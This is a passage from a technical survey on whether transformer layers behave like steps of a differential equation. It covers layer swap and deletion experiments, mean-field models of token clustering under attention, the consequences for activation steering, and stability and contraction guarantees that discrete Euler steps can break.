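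Language models may not be fully trained in this sense. Students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 early in training, and it lasted much longer when the teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs. Text is often like this, since many next tokens are nearly certain. Liu and colleagues still consider procedural assembly unlikely because it should give an exponent of 3 once training has converged. But a smooth computation that converges slowly could also produce the fit seen in language models.

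They also found that successive updates in language models point in only weakly related directions, whereas steps along a smooth path should point in nearly the same direction. This is weaker evidence against a smooth path than it seems, because successive updates were also far from aligned in the students of the smooth teacher.

Liu and colleagues conclude that ensemble averaging is the likely explanation, but say they cannot rule out other mechanisms with the same exponent. They also allow for limited composition, in which groups of layers have different roles and averaging happens within each group. In Pythia-12B, for example, one group of layers appeared to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and a later group used it to produce "Seattle".

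Ensemble averaging is a problem for an equation that follows each layer's own function smoothly through depth. It is less of a problem for Chizat's Mean ODE, which follows the average function, because squaring the sampling term in his error bound gives a loss term that falls like 1/N at fixed width. Weakly related updates are also consistent with the Mean ODE. If 100 updates have equal length and every pair is 84 degrees apart, their shared direction still accounts for about 92% of the squared length of their sum. The measurements could therefore come from a noisy sample of a smooth average, though nobody has shown that such an average exists for a trained language model.

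### Swapping, deleting and inserting layers

Changing the order or number of layers tests the two accounts more directly. Suppose that two neighbouring layers add f(x)/N and g(x)/N. If one swaps them, both updates still happen, but each function acts at a slightly different point. To leading order, the output changes by

(g′f − f′g)/N²,

where g′f is the change in g as its input moves along f. Deleting a layer removes a whole update, of size 1/N.

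For example, let N = 10, f(x) = 1 and g(x) = x, starting from x = 1. In the original order, the activation goes to 1.1 and then to 1.21. In the swapped order, it ends at 1.2, and with either layer deleted it ends at 1.1. The swap changes the result by only 0.01, even though the layers compute different functions.

On a smooth equation, f and g differ by only about 1/N, which makes the effect of a swap smaller still. Under ensemble averaging, they differ by an amount that does not shrink with depth. Similar calculations for other changes give the following sizes:

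| Change to the network | Smooth equation | Ensemble averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one layer | 1/N | 1/N |
| Swap two neighbours | 1/N³ | 1/N² |
| Replace a layer with a copy of its neighbour | 1/N² | 1/N |
| Insert one extra layer, interpolated between its neighbours | 1/N | 1/N |
| Double the number of layers and halve every update | 1/N | 1/N |
| Shuffle a long run of layers | does not shrink, if the rate of change varies with depth | about 1/√N or less |

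Inserting an interpolated layer has as large an effect as deleting a layer because the extra layer moves the activation further along the path. Refining the steps without lengthening the path requires shrinking the other updates too.

The most common experiments delete a single layer or make a single swap, but they are poor at distinguishing between the accounts. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, and deeper models were more robust. In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions. Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness to ensembles of shallow subnetworks, but a smooth equation also predicts that swaps do less harm than deletions. Neither account explains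 why deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed, taking the largest change over all tokens in ten mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the layers after it, although those late layers mattered for predicting the current token. Small steps and averaging both predict this weak dependence. Layers in the first half depended on each other much more, and some pairs interacted strongly although they were far apart. These interactions suggest composition, because if the layers followed a smooth equation, a layer's neighbours should take part in them almost equally.

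The same team trained linear maps from the activations of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seems to spread similar computations over more layers. It could be taking finer steps or averaging over more layers.

Replacement is more informative. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) overwrote one layer's weights with another's and, separately, exchanged the two layers. He measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. He counted two layers as computing meaningfully different functions if replacing one with the other gave a divergence of 0.10 or more.

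The results depend on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs had a replacement divergence below 0.05. In GPT-2 Medium, 22 of 23 pairs were below 0.10. In Qwen3-8B, no pair was below 0.10, although swapping two layers did much less damage than replacing one with the other. Its layers roughly commute but cannot substitute for each other, which fits small, dissimilar updates better than a smooth equation. The low values in Llama and GPT-2 are compatible with a smooth equation but do not establish one, because replacing a layer that contributes little would also give a low divergence. A sharper test would compare replacement with deletion across models with different numbers of layers N, since the ratio of replacement divergence to deletion divergence should fall like 1/N only if the layers follow a smooth equation.

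Inserting layers is harder to interpret. An intermediate layer can be built by averaging the weights of its neighbours, but Garcia found that this averaging can fail badly even where swapping the same layers is nearly harmless. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) points to a likely cause. Two layers may compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated neurons. A failure of averaged weights is therefore not evidence against a smooth equation.

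Even when a model works with added or repeated layers, the result may not support the continuous-time view. Some methods for deepening models insert a copy of a layer with its output matrices set to zero, so the copy has no effect until further training. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reruns layers of a trained model while keeping the activation close to its usual path. It treats the repeats as extra refinement steps, which could equally be steps along a continuous curve or further noisy corrections.

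Shuffling a long run of middle layers would distinguish the accounts more clearly, if the rate of change varies with depth. Lad and colleagues swapped only one pair of neighbouring layers at a time, which does not test this.

### Transformers built as differential equations

Designers can also make a transformer continuous in depth from the start. *Neural ODE Transformers* (Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses small networks that take a depth t and output the attention and feed-forward weights for that depth, so the weights vary smoothly by construction. The attention and feed-forward blocks act in parallel, so each layer is a single Euler step.

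These models matched or beat ordinary transformers of the same configuration on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a large set of web text, the continuous version of a large GPT-style model reached 15.43, against 15.64 for the ordinary version. For a Llama-style model with about a billion parameters, the figures were 9.68 and 10.17. Smoothness in depth therefore does not prevent good language modelling at this scale. Using the same weights at every depth was much worse, raising perplexity from 22.87 to 36.27 on a smaller dataset.

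Tong and colleagues also trained a model with 18 steps and then fine-tuned it with 9, 12 or 24. The good results do not show that the trained equation gives the same answer at any step size, because they fine-tuned the model after changing the number of steps. The eigenvalues of the attention matrices changed smoothly with depth in their model but followed no clear pattern in ordinary transformers, a further sign that standard training does not produce smooth weights.

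*Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* describes a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters, in which a differential equation replaces the two middle layers. The equation includes a control input u for steering. After training on the prompt "The movie was...", the model gave "good" a probability of 98.0% at u = +1 and "bad" a probability of 88.1% at u = −1. "Good" already had a probability of 91.4% at u = 0, so only the negative direction is a demanding test.

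The paper also compares the path produced by the four Euler steps used in training with one from a high-precision solver. They differed by only 0.068%, which shows that this block follows its equation. The test was easy to pass because training had reduced the factor that multiplies the updates to 0.065, or about 0.016 per step. The equation also contains no attention, and after only 500 training steps the language model still had a loss of 6.45, a perplexity of about 630. The test does not apply to an ordinary transformer, because its weights do not define a rate of change between layers.

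A designer can supply such a rate after training. *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) starts from trained Qwen3 models and replaces each attention and feed-forward update with the solution of its own differential equation over one unit of time. A single Euler step reproduces the original update, while a more accurate solver generally gives a different one. The paper calls the result piecewise continuous because the equation changes twice in every transformer layer, and says it should not be read as one neural ODE with the same weights throughout.

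## Mean-field models of attention and what they predict

The stability of a network that follows a differential equation depends on which equation it follows. The full equation for a trained transformer is too complicated to analyse, so mathematicians study a simpler one that keeps attention and normalization and leaves out almost everything else. They can then work out by hand what happens in this model to a steering vector after the layer that adds it.

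### Tokens as points on a sphere

The model treats each token as a point on a sphere of radius 1. Only directions matter, which is roughly true of a real transformer because every block reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream. Attention gives each token a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, multiplied by a *value matrix* V. Two more matrices, the *query* matrix Q and the *key* matrix K, determine the weights. In the simplest version all three are the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, so tokens attend most to tokens that point in a similar direction. Token i gives token j the weight

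aᵢⱼ = exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) / Σₖ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xₖ⟩).

Here ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is the cosine of the angle between the two tokens, and a larger β makes attention more selective. With depth as time, Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, writes the motion of each token as

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ),

where Pᵢ removes the part of the average that lies along xᵢ itself. What remains turns the token towards the average without changing its length.

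Suppose there are only two tokens, at right angles to each other. With β = 1, each puts a weight of 0.73 on itself and 0.27 on the other, so it turns towards the other at 0.27 radians, or about 15 degrees, per unit of time. With β = 5, the weight on the other token is 0.0067, and each turns at 0.4 degrees per unit of time. If each layer counts as one Euler step of size 1, a 32-layer model runs for 32 units of time.

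Unlike this model, working language models have weights that change from layer to layer, many attention heads per layer, and feed-forward blocks. Text-generating models also have a causal mask, which most versions of the mean-field model lack. The mean-field model puts each token back on the sphere after attention, as the original transformer did, whereas GPT and Llama models normalize only the copy that each block takes as input. Rigollet expects that one could add heads and feed-forward blocks without altering the core behaviour. But Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025) write in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* that the effect of feed-forward blocks still needs investigation and probably depends on how large they are relative to attention.

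### The limit of many tokens

Each token's motion depends on the others only through an average, so it doesn't matter which token is which, and we can describe them all by their distribution over the sphere. In the mean-field limit, where the number of tokens is very large, this distribution becomes a smooth density that flows like a fluid.

*Emergence of Meta-Stable Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) proves that the mean-field limit is accurate at any fixed depth. If the starting distribution of N tokens approaches some density as N grows, their distribution at time t approaches the solution of the fluid equation. But the error bound grows exponentially with t, and a counterexample in the paper shows that no bound can hold uniformly for all times.

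The mean-field model and a finite set of tokens can behave differently when the tokens start out evenly spread. In the mean-field model, a perfectly even density never changes, because by symmetry it exerts no net pull in any direction. N randomly placed tokens are always slightly uneven, by about 1/√N, and attention amplifies the unevenness exponentially. It becomes visible after a time proportional to log N, so a million tokens stay evenly spread about twice as long as a thousand.

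### Clusters that merge and clusters that last

Rigollet states a theorem that, for any value of β, two or more tokens in at least three dimensions converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement. Two exactly opposite tokens are an exception because they never move, but the slightest sideways displacement brings them together. The proof uses an interaction energy, the sum of exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) over all pairs, which never decreases as the tokens move. Every path leads to a resting state, and every resting state except a single cluster is a saddle, which almost any small disturbance upsets.

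If all the tokens start in the same half of the sphere, they converge to a single cluster exponentially fast. Randomly placed tokens meet this condition whenever their vectors have at least as many entries as there are tokens, as with a 4,000-token prompt in a model of width 4,096. The known results are weaker for infinitely many tokens. In *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove exponentially fast clustering only for small β and for starting densities whose average is not zero. For β of 100 or more, they construct an arrangement that does not move, even though it is not a single cluster.

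The tokens usually form several clusters long before they reach a single point. If they start in well-separated groups, each group contracts within a time proportional to β. The clusters then last for a time that grows exponentially with β, and the closest two merge first. For example, with β = 10, two equal-sized clusters at right angles take about 1,100 units of time to merge, and they move only 0.17 degrees closer in the first 32 units. For a model with a few dozen layers, these long-lived clusters are therefore the relevant prediction unless β is small. If the tokens start evenly spread on a circle, the number of clusters grows roughly in proportion to √β.

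Rigollet's example from a trained network is ALBERT XLarge, a 24-layer language model in which the cosine similarities between tokens move towards 1 with depth. But ALBERT is unusually close to the simplified model, since it uses the same weights in every layer and has no causal mask. Sharing weights also makes it possible to run the model past its trained depth, and the example runs it for 48 layers instead of 24.

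With other weight matrices, tokens may behave differently. Bruno and colleagues' 2025 paper covers general Q, K and V when β is large. At first the tokens hardly interact, and each moves towards the directions that the matrix VKᵀQ stretches most, so attention acts much like a linear layer followed by normalization. Later, over times proportional to β, the tokens either gather into clusters or spread out, depending on the signs in the matrices. If V is a rotation, they can also circle forever.

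In *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025) drop normalization, so tokens can also change length. They prove that all tokens shrink to zero under some conditions on the matrices and grow without limit under others. When they removed normalization and feed-forward blocks from GPT-2, its tokens grew. They also trained a complete 24-layer model with constraints on its matrices, and tokens in the later layers formed groups with similar directions. This suggests that tokens can still cluster by direction when feed-forward blocks are included, although the constraints favoured clustering.

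A causal mask makes token order matter. The first token attends only to itself, so with identity matrices it never moves, and the second can only move towards the first. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) predicts where long-lived clusters form by going through the tokens in order. A token becomes a centre if it is far enough from all earlier centres, and centres that are also far from every other earlier token last longest. When the value matrix is symmetric but not the identity, the tokens can end up in two clusters. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) partially proves a conjecture that they converge to two opposite points on the sphere.

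### The equation for equally spaced tokens

If every pair of tokens starts at the same angle, symmetry keeps all the angles equal. A single number, the shared cosine ρ, then describes all n tokens, and Rigollet gives its equation:

dρ/dt = 2e^(βρ)(1 − ρ)((n − 1)ρ + 1) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βρ)).

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so ρ = 0 is a natural starting point. For ten tokens, solving the equation gives these times:

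| Shared cosine | Time with β = 1 | Time with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.99 | 3.6 | 11.7 |

With β = 5, the tokens stay almost perpendicular to each other for most of the time and then come together quickly. With β = 20, they would take about nine million units of time to come together. So the theorem that all tokens cluster for every β doesn't determine whether they would cluster within a 32-layer model. They would have merged by the last layer at β = 1 or 5 but would hardly have moved at β = 20.

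Near the end, 1 − ρ shrinks like e^(−2t), but the rate depends on where the model normalizes. In GPT and Llama models, the residual stream can grow longer with depth, and a push of the same size turns a long vector less than a short one. Rigollet shows that in this case 1 − ρ shrinks only like 1/t². Suppose that each token in a tight cluster starts with length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1. After 32 layers, the token's length is 33, and its sideways distance from the cluster's average direction is 1/33 of what it was. Under the exponential rule, that fraction would be e^(−32), or about 10^(−14).

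### Long contexts

Selective attention becomes harder as the context grows, because many small attention weights add up. Rigollet analyses the case where β rises with the number of tokens n as β = γ log n, a rule that some long-context models follow. If every pair of tokens has the same positive cosine similarity ρ, a sharp transition occurs at γ = 1/(1 − ρ).

For 100,000 tokens with ρ = 0.5, the transition is at γ = 2, or β ≈ 23. At γ = 1, 99.7% of a token's attention goes to the other tokens, and every token receives nearly the same average. At γ = 3, 99.7% goes to the token itself. At γ = 2, attention is split equally between the token and all the others combined, and the cosine between the outputs of two tokens is 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ) = 0.8. The theorem gives the limit as n grows, for the output of one attention block before the residual connection adds it to the token.

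Steering a single token can substantially affect a small set of others only near the transition. Below it, the steered token is one of 100,000 in an average that all tokens share, so it barely affects the others. Above it, tokens barely affect one another.

### What the model implies for steering

The following calculations are consequences of the simplified model, not published findings about steering. Suppose that n tokens have gathered near a point c, all matrices are the identity and there is no mask. Let dᵢ be token i's small sideways offset from c. The cosines are all almost 1, so every attention weight is close to 1/n and each token moves towards the plain average:

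dᵢ′ = mean(d) − dᵢ.

The average offset stays constant, while each token's distance from it shrinks like e^(−t). If we steer one token out of ten by an offset of 1, the average offset becomes 0.1. After one unit of time, the steered token's offset is 0.43 and the others' are 0.06, and eventually all ten reach 0.1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, every token would end up with an offset of only 0.001. But if we add the same vector to all the tokens, the average shifts by that full vector and stays there.

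This result also holds in discrete time. Each layer adds the average to every token and rescales the token to length 1, which halves the token's distance from the average. The final common shift is still one tenth.

Whether the shift lasts depends on the value matrix, however. If V is symmetric, c must be one of its eigenvectors, with some eigenvalue λ. A common shift along another eigenvector, with eigenvalue μ, then scales as e^((μ−λ)t). With λ = 1 and μ = 0.8, 14% of the shift remains after 10 units of time and 0.2% after 32. The shift lasted with the identity matrix only because all its eigenvalues are equal. With V = −I, tokens repel each other and the equation becomes dᵢ′ = dᵢ − mean(d), so a difference between tokens grows exponentially. Attention can therefore preserve, erase or amplify a steering vector, and predicting which requires knowing the value matrices.

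A causal mask changes the result again, even with identity matrices. Token k now moves towards the average of the first k tokens only:

dₖ′ = mean(d₁, …, dₖ) − dₖ.

The first token stays where it is, and all the others drift to it. Shifting the first of ten tokens by 1 eventually shifts all ten by 1. Shifting the tenth has no lasting effect, because its offset shrinks like e^(−0.9t) and no later token attends to it. Steering methods commonly change the last token or all tokens, and in this version of the model only the change to the first token lasts.

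Trained models only partly match this picture. Liu and colleagues found that in Pythia-410M, the first tokens of documents stayed nearly still through the middle layers, but almost all other tokens kept turning, so they had not settled at a cluster.

If there are several long-lived clusters, the size of the push matters too. For example, if two equally large clusters are at right angles, β = 10, and a token lies between them, 30 degrees from the first and 60 degrees from the second, then the first pulls it about 22 times as strongly as the second. A steering vector that turns the token 10 degrees toward the second cluster leaves it closer to the first, and it moves back there. After a turn of 30 degrees, the second cluster pulls about 22 times as strongly as the first and keeps the token. Each cluster has a region around it that holds tokens in, somewhat like a safe region in control theory.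 The region lasts only as long as the clusters do, and nothing in the model connects it to safe text.

### Adding feed-forward blocks

Feed-forward blocks act on each token separately, so they can pull tokens apart after attention has drawn them together. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, add them to the model as a second force:

duᵢ/dt = (1/sᵢ) Pᵢ(Aᵢ + Φᵢ),

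where uᵢ is the token's direction, Aᵢ the output of attention and Φᵢ the output of the feed-forward block. The number sᵢ is the length of the token's vector. They prove that the mean-field limit still exists if the feed-forward function has a finite Lipschitz constant, but only for attention without a mask.

One study measured the direction in which each layer of six trained models turned each token, and compared it with the direction in which attention alone would have turned it. The study defined the *angular deficit* as 1 minus the cosine between the two directions. The deficit is 0 if the directions agree and 1 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.41 in GPT-2 and 0.63 in Llama-3-8B, so a model with attention alone predicts the direction of movement badly.

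The deficit doesn't test the equation with feed-forward blocks included. A layer's total update is by definition the sum of its attention and feed-forward outputs, so adding the feed-forward output must bring the deficit to zero whether or not depth behaves like continuous time. The deficit also doesn't show that feed-forward blocks oppose clustering. If the two outputs were perpendicular, a feed-forward output 1.4 times as long as the attention output would give a deficit of 0.41, and one 2.5 times as long would give 0.63.

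Mudarisov and colleagues measured clustering more directly, using the diversity of a set of token directions, which they define as 1 minus the squared length of the directions' average. Diversity is 0 if all tokens point the same way and 1 if they cancel out. Attention often lowered it, and the feed-forward block that followed often raised it again. This supports the idea that attention draws tokens together in real models, but the clustering theorem leaves out each layer's feed-forward block, which often spreads them apart again.

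The team also split each feed-forward output into a radial part, which lies along the token's current direction and changes only its length, and a tangential part, which changes its direction. Keeping only the tangential part raised the language-modelling loss by 0.07 to 1.72, depending on the model. Keeping only the radial part raised it by 7.19 to 12.96, about as much as removing the feed-forward blocks. They conclude that feed-forward blocks work mainly by changing the direction of tokens.

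The radial part is a single direction out of hundreds or thousands, and keeping any other single direction might do as much damage. Its failure is therefore less informative than the success of the tangential part. But keeping only the tangential part can still raise loss by 1.72, which multiplies perplexity by 5.6, so changes in length matter a good deal in some transformers. A model of directions on a sphere leaves those changes out.

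Another experiment tests whether the updates are small enough for a continuous description. In most transformers the feed-forward block reads the result of attention, whereas a differential equation adds both forces at the same point. The two versions of a layer are

x + A(x) + Φ(x + A(x)) and x + A(x) + Φ(x).

If every update has size τ, applying attention and then the feed-forward block differs from applying both to the same input by a term of order τ², so with small steps the parallel version could replace the sequential one. Mudarisov and colleagues scored each layer by how much its feed-forward output changed when it read the token from before attention. In GPT-2-large, making the 18 lowest-scoring layers parallel, half of the model, raised the loss by 0.02, while making four high-scoring layers parallel raised it by 0.29. In Mistral-7B, the same change raised the loss by 0.009 for eight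 low-scoring layers and by 0.71 for four high-scoring ones.

So the small-step description fits some layers of a model and fails in others. A low score doesn't show that a layer follows a smooth equation, because the score doesn't measure how much neighbouring layers differ. A high score is clearer evidence against treating the layer as one small step, and a guarantee for the whole depth has to include the high-scoring layers.

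Mudarisov and colleagues prove that, in a model with feed-forward blocks, a token never leaves a region around the output direction of a single feed-forward neuron if, everywhere on the region's edge, that neuron's inward pull outweighs attention and all other neurons combined. They describe this as a special case, not the typical one, and their results from four trained models are consistent with that. They searched these models for directions in which a token would come almost to rest, using a simplified equation that ignores differences between tokens. Of 140 candidates, only 8 appeared to attract nearby directions from all sides, while 116 looked like saddles, which attract in some directions and repel in others. The candidates were only approximate resting points, but the search gives little support to the idea that a steering vector merely has to push a token into the nearest stable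 region.

### How training changes the picture

The clustering theorems take the weights as given. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) study what happens when some of the weights are trained. They keep the attention matrices fixed and train only the feed-forward blocks, with a penalty on large weights and a loss that depends on the final token distribution. They also add a little random noise to each token.

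In this model, tokens pass through three phases. Attention first draws them into a cluster, they stay there through most of the layers, and near the end the feed-forward blocks push them out again, towards a distribution with a lower loss. The push comes late because of the penalty. Attention would undo an early push, so the network would have to keep incurring the penalty to maintain it, whereas a late push reaches the output before attention can reverse it.

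A single step of gradient descent is already enough to produce the escape. Starting from tokens in a cluster and feed-forward weights of zero, the error signal from backpropagation is strongest at the last layer and fades towards the earlier ones. The first update therefore changes the late layers most. For fully optimized weights, Isobe and colleagues prove that the energy gap between the tokens and a perfectly clustered state is at most

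C(e^(−at) + e^(−a(T−t)))

at depth t in a network of total depth T. The bound is large near the input and the output and tiny in between.

The theorem's conditions are restrictive. The attention matrix must be symmetric and positive definite with a single largest eigenvalue, the tokens must already lean towards a cluster, and the possible improvement in loss must be small compared with the weight penalty. Simulations with 64 tokens on a circle showed the three phases under a wider range of settings, including without noise. Isobe and colleagues do not claim that pretrained transformers behave this way.

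In this model, steering involves the same trade-off as training. A small perturbation in the middle layers shrinks before it reaches the output, while an equal one near the end persists. One could test this in a real transformer by adding vectors of equal relative size at different depths and measuring how much of each remains in the last layer. If a perturbation grew instead, that would be evidence against the clustering picture.

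### Reachability with weights as the control

Control theorists call a state *reachable* if some choice of control takes the system there. Several papers prove that transformers can reach a wide range of states, but the control in these theorems is usually the set of weights, which the designer can choose separately at every depth. Isobe and colleagues likewise treat training as a control problem with the feed-forward weights as the control. Activation steering keeps a finished model's weights fixed, so reachability results that rely on choosing the weights do not guarantee that steering can reach the same states.

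Alcalde, Ji and Zuazua (2026), in *Reachability and Asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer Dynamics*, give an especially clear example. They drop normalization and make the feed-forward block affine, which means that it multiplies the token by a matrix A and adds a vector b. If the tokens start with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, it then stays Gaussian, so its mean m and covariance Σ describe it completely. They follow

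m′ = (A + V + VΣB)m + b,

Σ′ = AΣ + ΣAᵀ + VΣBΣ + ΣBᵀΣVᵀ,

where B combines the query and key matrices. Alcalde and colleagues prove that, with a suitable choice of A, B, V and b at each depth, the distribution can reach any target mean and any target covariance of the same rank, in any given time. The rank can't change because the tokens all undergo the same invertible linear map, which cannot flatten the cloud of tokens or give it a new dimension.

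Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. In this model, that has the same effect as changing b, which appears only in the equation for the mean. Steering could therefore move the mean anywhere, but it would not change how the covariance develops. If harmless and harmful prompts produced distributions with different covariances, a fixed vector could match their means but not their covariances.

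Closed-loop steering is more powerful. Suppose the controller adds Gx + g, where x is the token's current activation and the matrix G and vector g can be chosen freely at each depth. G acts as a change to A and g as a change to b, so the controller can reach every target that the theorem allows. This follows from the equations above, though Alcalde and colleagues do not discuss steering. This kind of steering requires a full matrix at every depth and sets no limit on the size of the corrections, whereas practical methods try to keep them small so that the model still writes good text.

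Real transformers only partly satisfy the Gaussian assumption. Alcalde and colleagues fed random Gaussian vectors, not text, into ModernBERT, a 22-layer language encoder, and Tiny-DeiT, a 12-layer image model. The distribution of activations stayed fairly close to Gaussian through the early and middle layers but diverged from it later. Even in the simplified model, a mixture of two Gaussians, such as one for harmless and one for harmful prompts, does not remain a mixture of two Gaussians.

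They also prove that the covariance becomes infinite in finite time if V and B are both positive definite and the feed-forward matrix does not counteract the growth. In a modified Tiny-DeiT without normalization, positive V and B made the covariance grow rapidly, while V and B of opposite signs kept it bounded. But the covariance becomes infinite only in the continuous equation. For example, in one dimension with A = 0 and V = B = 1, a variance that starts at 0.1 becomes infinite at t = 5. The corresponding discrete layers multiply each token's deviation from the mean by 1 + Σ, and the variance after five layers is 0.49.

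## Stability and smoothness guarantees, and what discrete layers do to them

A transformer could follow a differential equation closely and still offer no guarantee about steering, because the equation itself might be unstable. "Stable" also has several meanings. Zhao and colleagues' survey points to Lyapunov stability criteria and barrier certificates as ways to make networks more robust and safer to deploy. The two methods give different guarantees about a steered activation, and discrete layers can undermine both guarantees.

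### Five properties and what they promise

Lipschitz continuity is a form of smoothness. A function F has it if its Lipschitz constant L is finite:

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

For a differentiable function, the smallest Lipschitz constant L is the largest norm of its Jacobian. If F is the rate of change in dx/dt = F(x), solutions are unique, and after time t the distance between two solutions is between e^(−Lt) and e^(Lt) times its initial value. With L = 1 and t = 3, the effect of a steering vector of length 1 could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 20 in size. The bound limits how fast solutions can move apart but does not guarantee that they converge, since dx/dt = x and dx/dt = −x both have L = 1, yet solutions of the first move apart while solutions of the second come together.

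Lyapunov stability concerns a resting point, a state where the rate of change is zero. The point is stable if solutions stay as close to it as one likes, for all time, provided they start close enough. It is asymptotically stable if nearby solutions also converge to it. The usual proof finds a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and never increasing along a solution. For steering, stability means that a small enough push away from the resting point has only a small effect. This may not hold for large pushes, and without asymptotic stability even a small effect may last forever. A forward pass has no obvious resting point, so Nguyen and colleagues instead analyse the error, which is the difference between the average activation and its target.

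Contraction needs no resting point. It requires a rate c > 0 such that any two solutions satisfy

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^(−ct) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

Under contraction, every disturbance fades, including a steering vector added only once. If each layer shrinks differences by 10%, only about 12% of the vector is left after 20 layers. Contraction therefore helps a controller that keeps correcting the activation but works against one that pushes it only once. It also doesn't guarantee that the path to which all solutions converge leads to acceptable text.

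Input-to-state stability allows for disturbances that never stop. Nguyen and colleagues prove a discrete version for their steering error e after k layers:

‖e(k)‖ ≤ qᵏ ‖e(0)‖ + (1 − qᵏ)/(1 − q) × w,

where q is less than 1 and w is the size of the largest disturbance. The first term fades, and the second stays bounded. However, "bounded" need not mean small. With q = 0.95, w = 0.1 and a starting error of 1, the bound after 32 layers is 1.8, so the error may have grown even though the system is input-to-state stable. An incremental version, which Marino, Modugno and Cognetti (2026), in *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, use for a transformer that helps to fly a drone, compares two trajectories with different inputs instead of one trajectory with its target.

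A region is forward invariant if solutions that start in it never leave. One way to prove this is to find a barrier function h that is non-negative exactly on the region and does not decrease along solutions at the region's edge. The edge must be smooth, and h must have a non-zero gradient there. An activation steered into such a region stays inside, but forward invariance doesn't guarantee that an activation outside will enter, or determine where in the region it ends up.

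Four one-dimensional equations show how the properties come apart:

| Equation | Lipschitz | 0 is Lyapunov stable | Contracting | Input-to-state stable around 0 | Never leaves [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = x | yes | no | no | no | no |
| dx/dt = 0 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| dx/dt = −x | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| dx/dt = x − x³ | on bounded sets | no | no | no | yes |

In the last equation, states move away from 0 towards 1 or −1. A state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there, but if it starts near 0, a tiny disturbance determines which end it moves towards.

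### How a stable equation can give unstable layers

Solutions of dx/dt = −2.5x decay to almost nothing within ten units of time. An Euler step of size 1, however, takes x to x − 2.5x = −1.5x. The state changes sign and grows by half at every step, so after ten layers it is about 58 times as large as at the start. Any step smaller than 0.8 restores the decay. A step of 1/4, for example, multiplies the state by 0.375. But someone steering a finished model cannot choose smaller steps, because using steps of 1/4 would mean dividing every update by four and using four times as many layers, which gives a different network.

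Euler steps can also lose stability without overshooting. Suppose a point in the plane circles the origin at one radian per unit of time while its distance from the origin shrinks at a rate of 0.1. After ten units of time, the distance has fallen to 37% of its original value. Euler steps of size 1 instead move the point along straight lines that lead out of the circle, so the distance grows by 35% with each step and about 19-fold over ten layers.

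The general comparison uses the Jacobian J of the update f. The equation dx/dt = f(x) contracts at rate c, in ordinary distance, if vᵀJv ≤ −c for every direction v of length 1 at every state. This means that the two ends of any small difference move towards each other. The layer x + f(x) contracts if the norm of I + J stays below some q < 1 at every state, where I is the identity matrix. For a step of size h,

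‖(I + hJ)v‖² = 1 + 2h vᵀJv + h²‖Jv‖² ≤ 1 − 2hc + h²L².

The right-hand side is below 1 when h < 2c/L². For dx/dt = −2.5x, both c and L are 2.5, which gives the limit of 0.8. For the circling point, c is only 0.1 while L is about 1, so h must be below about 0.2.

Contracting layers always give a contracting differential equation. If ‖I + J‖ ≤ q < 1, then vᵀJv = vᵀ(I + J)v − 1 ≤ q − 1 < 0 for every unit vector v. The transfer argument relies on the converse, which is false.

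Researchers who study recurrent networks, which apply the same map repeatedly, treat continuous and discrete time separately. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives conditions for each, covering two common types of recurrent network. In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) find that continuous-time networks with non-decreasing activation functions allow the largest set of weights.

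A step limit also appears in transformers designed to be stable. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, build feed-forward layers of the form x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b), where σ is ReLU. Each layer is an Euler step of an equation that never moves two solutions farther apart, however large the matrix W is. The layer itself has this property only if τ is at most 2/‖W‖². With W = 2 and b = 0 in one dimension, the limit is 0.5, and a step of 1 would turn every positive x into −3x. For their attention layers, the limit depends on how large the incoming tokens can be, so each layer needs its own limit.

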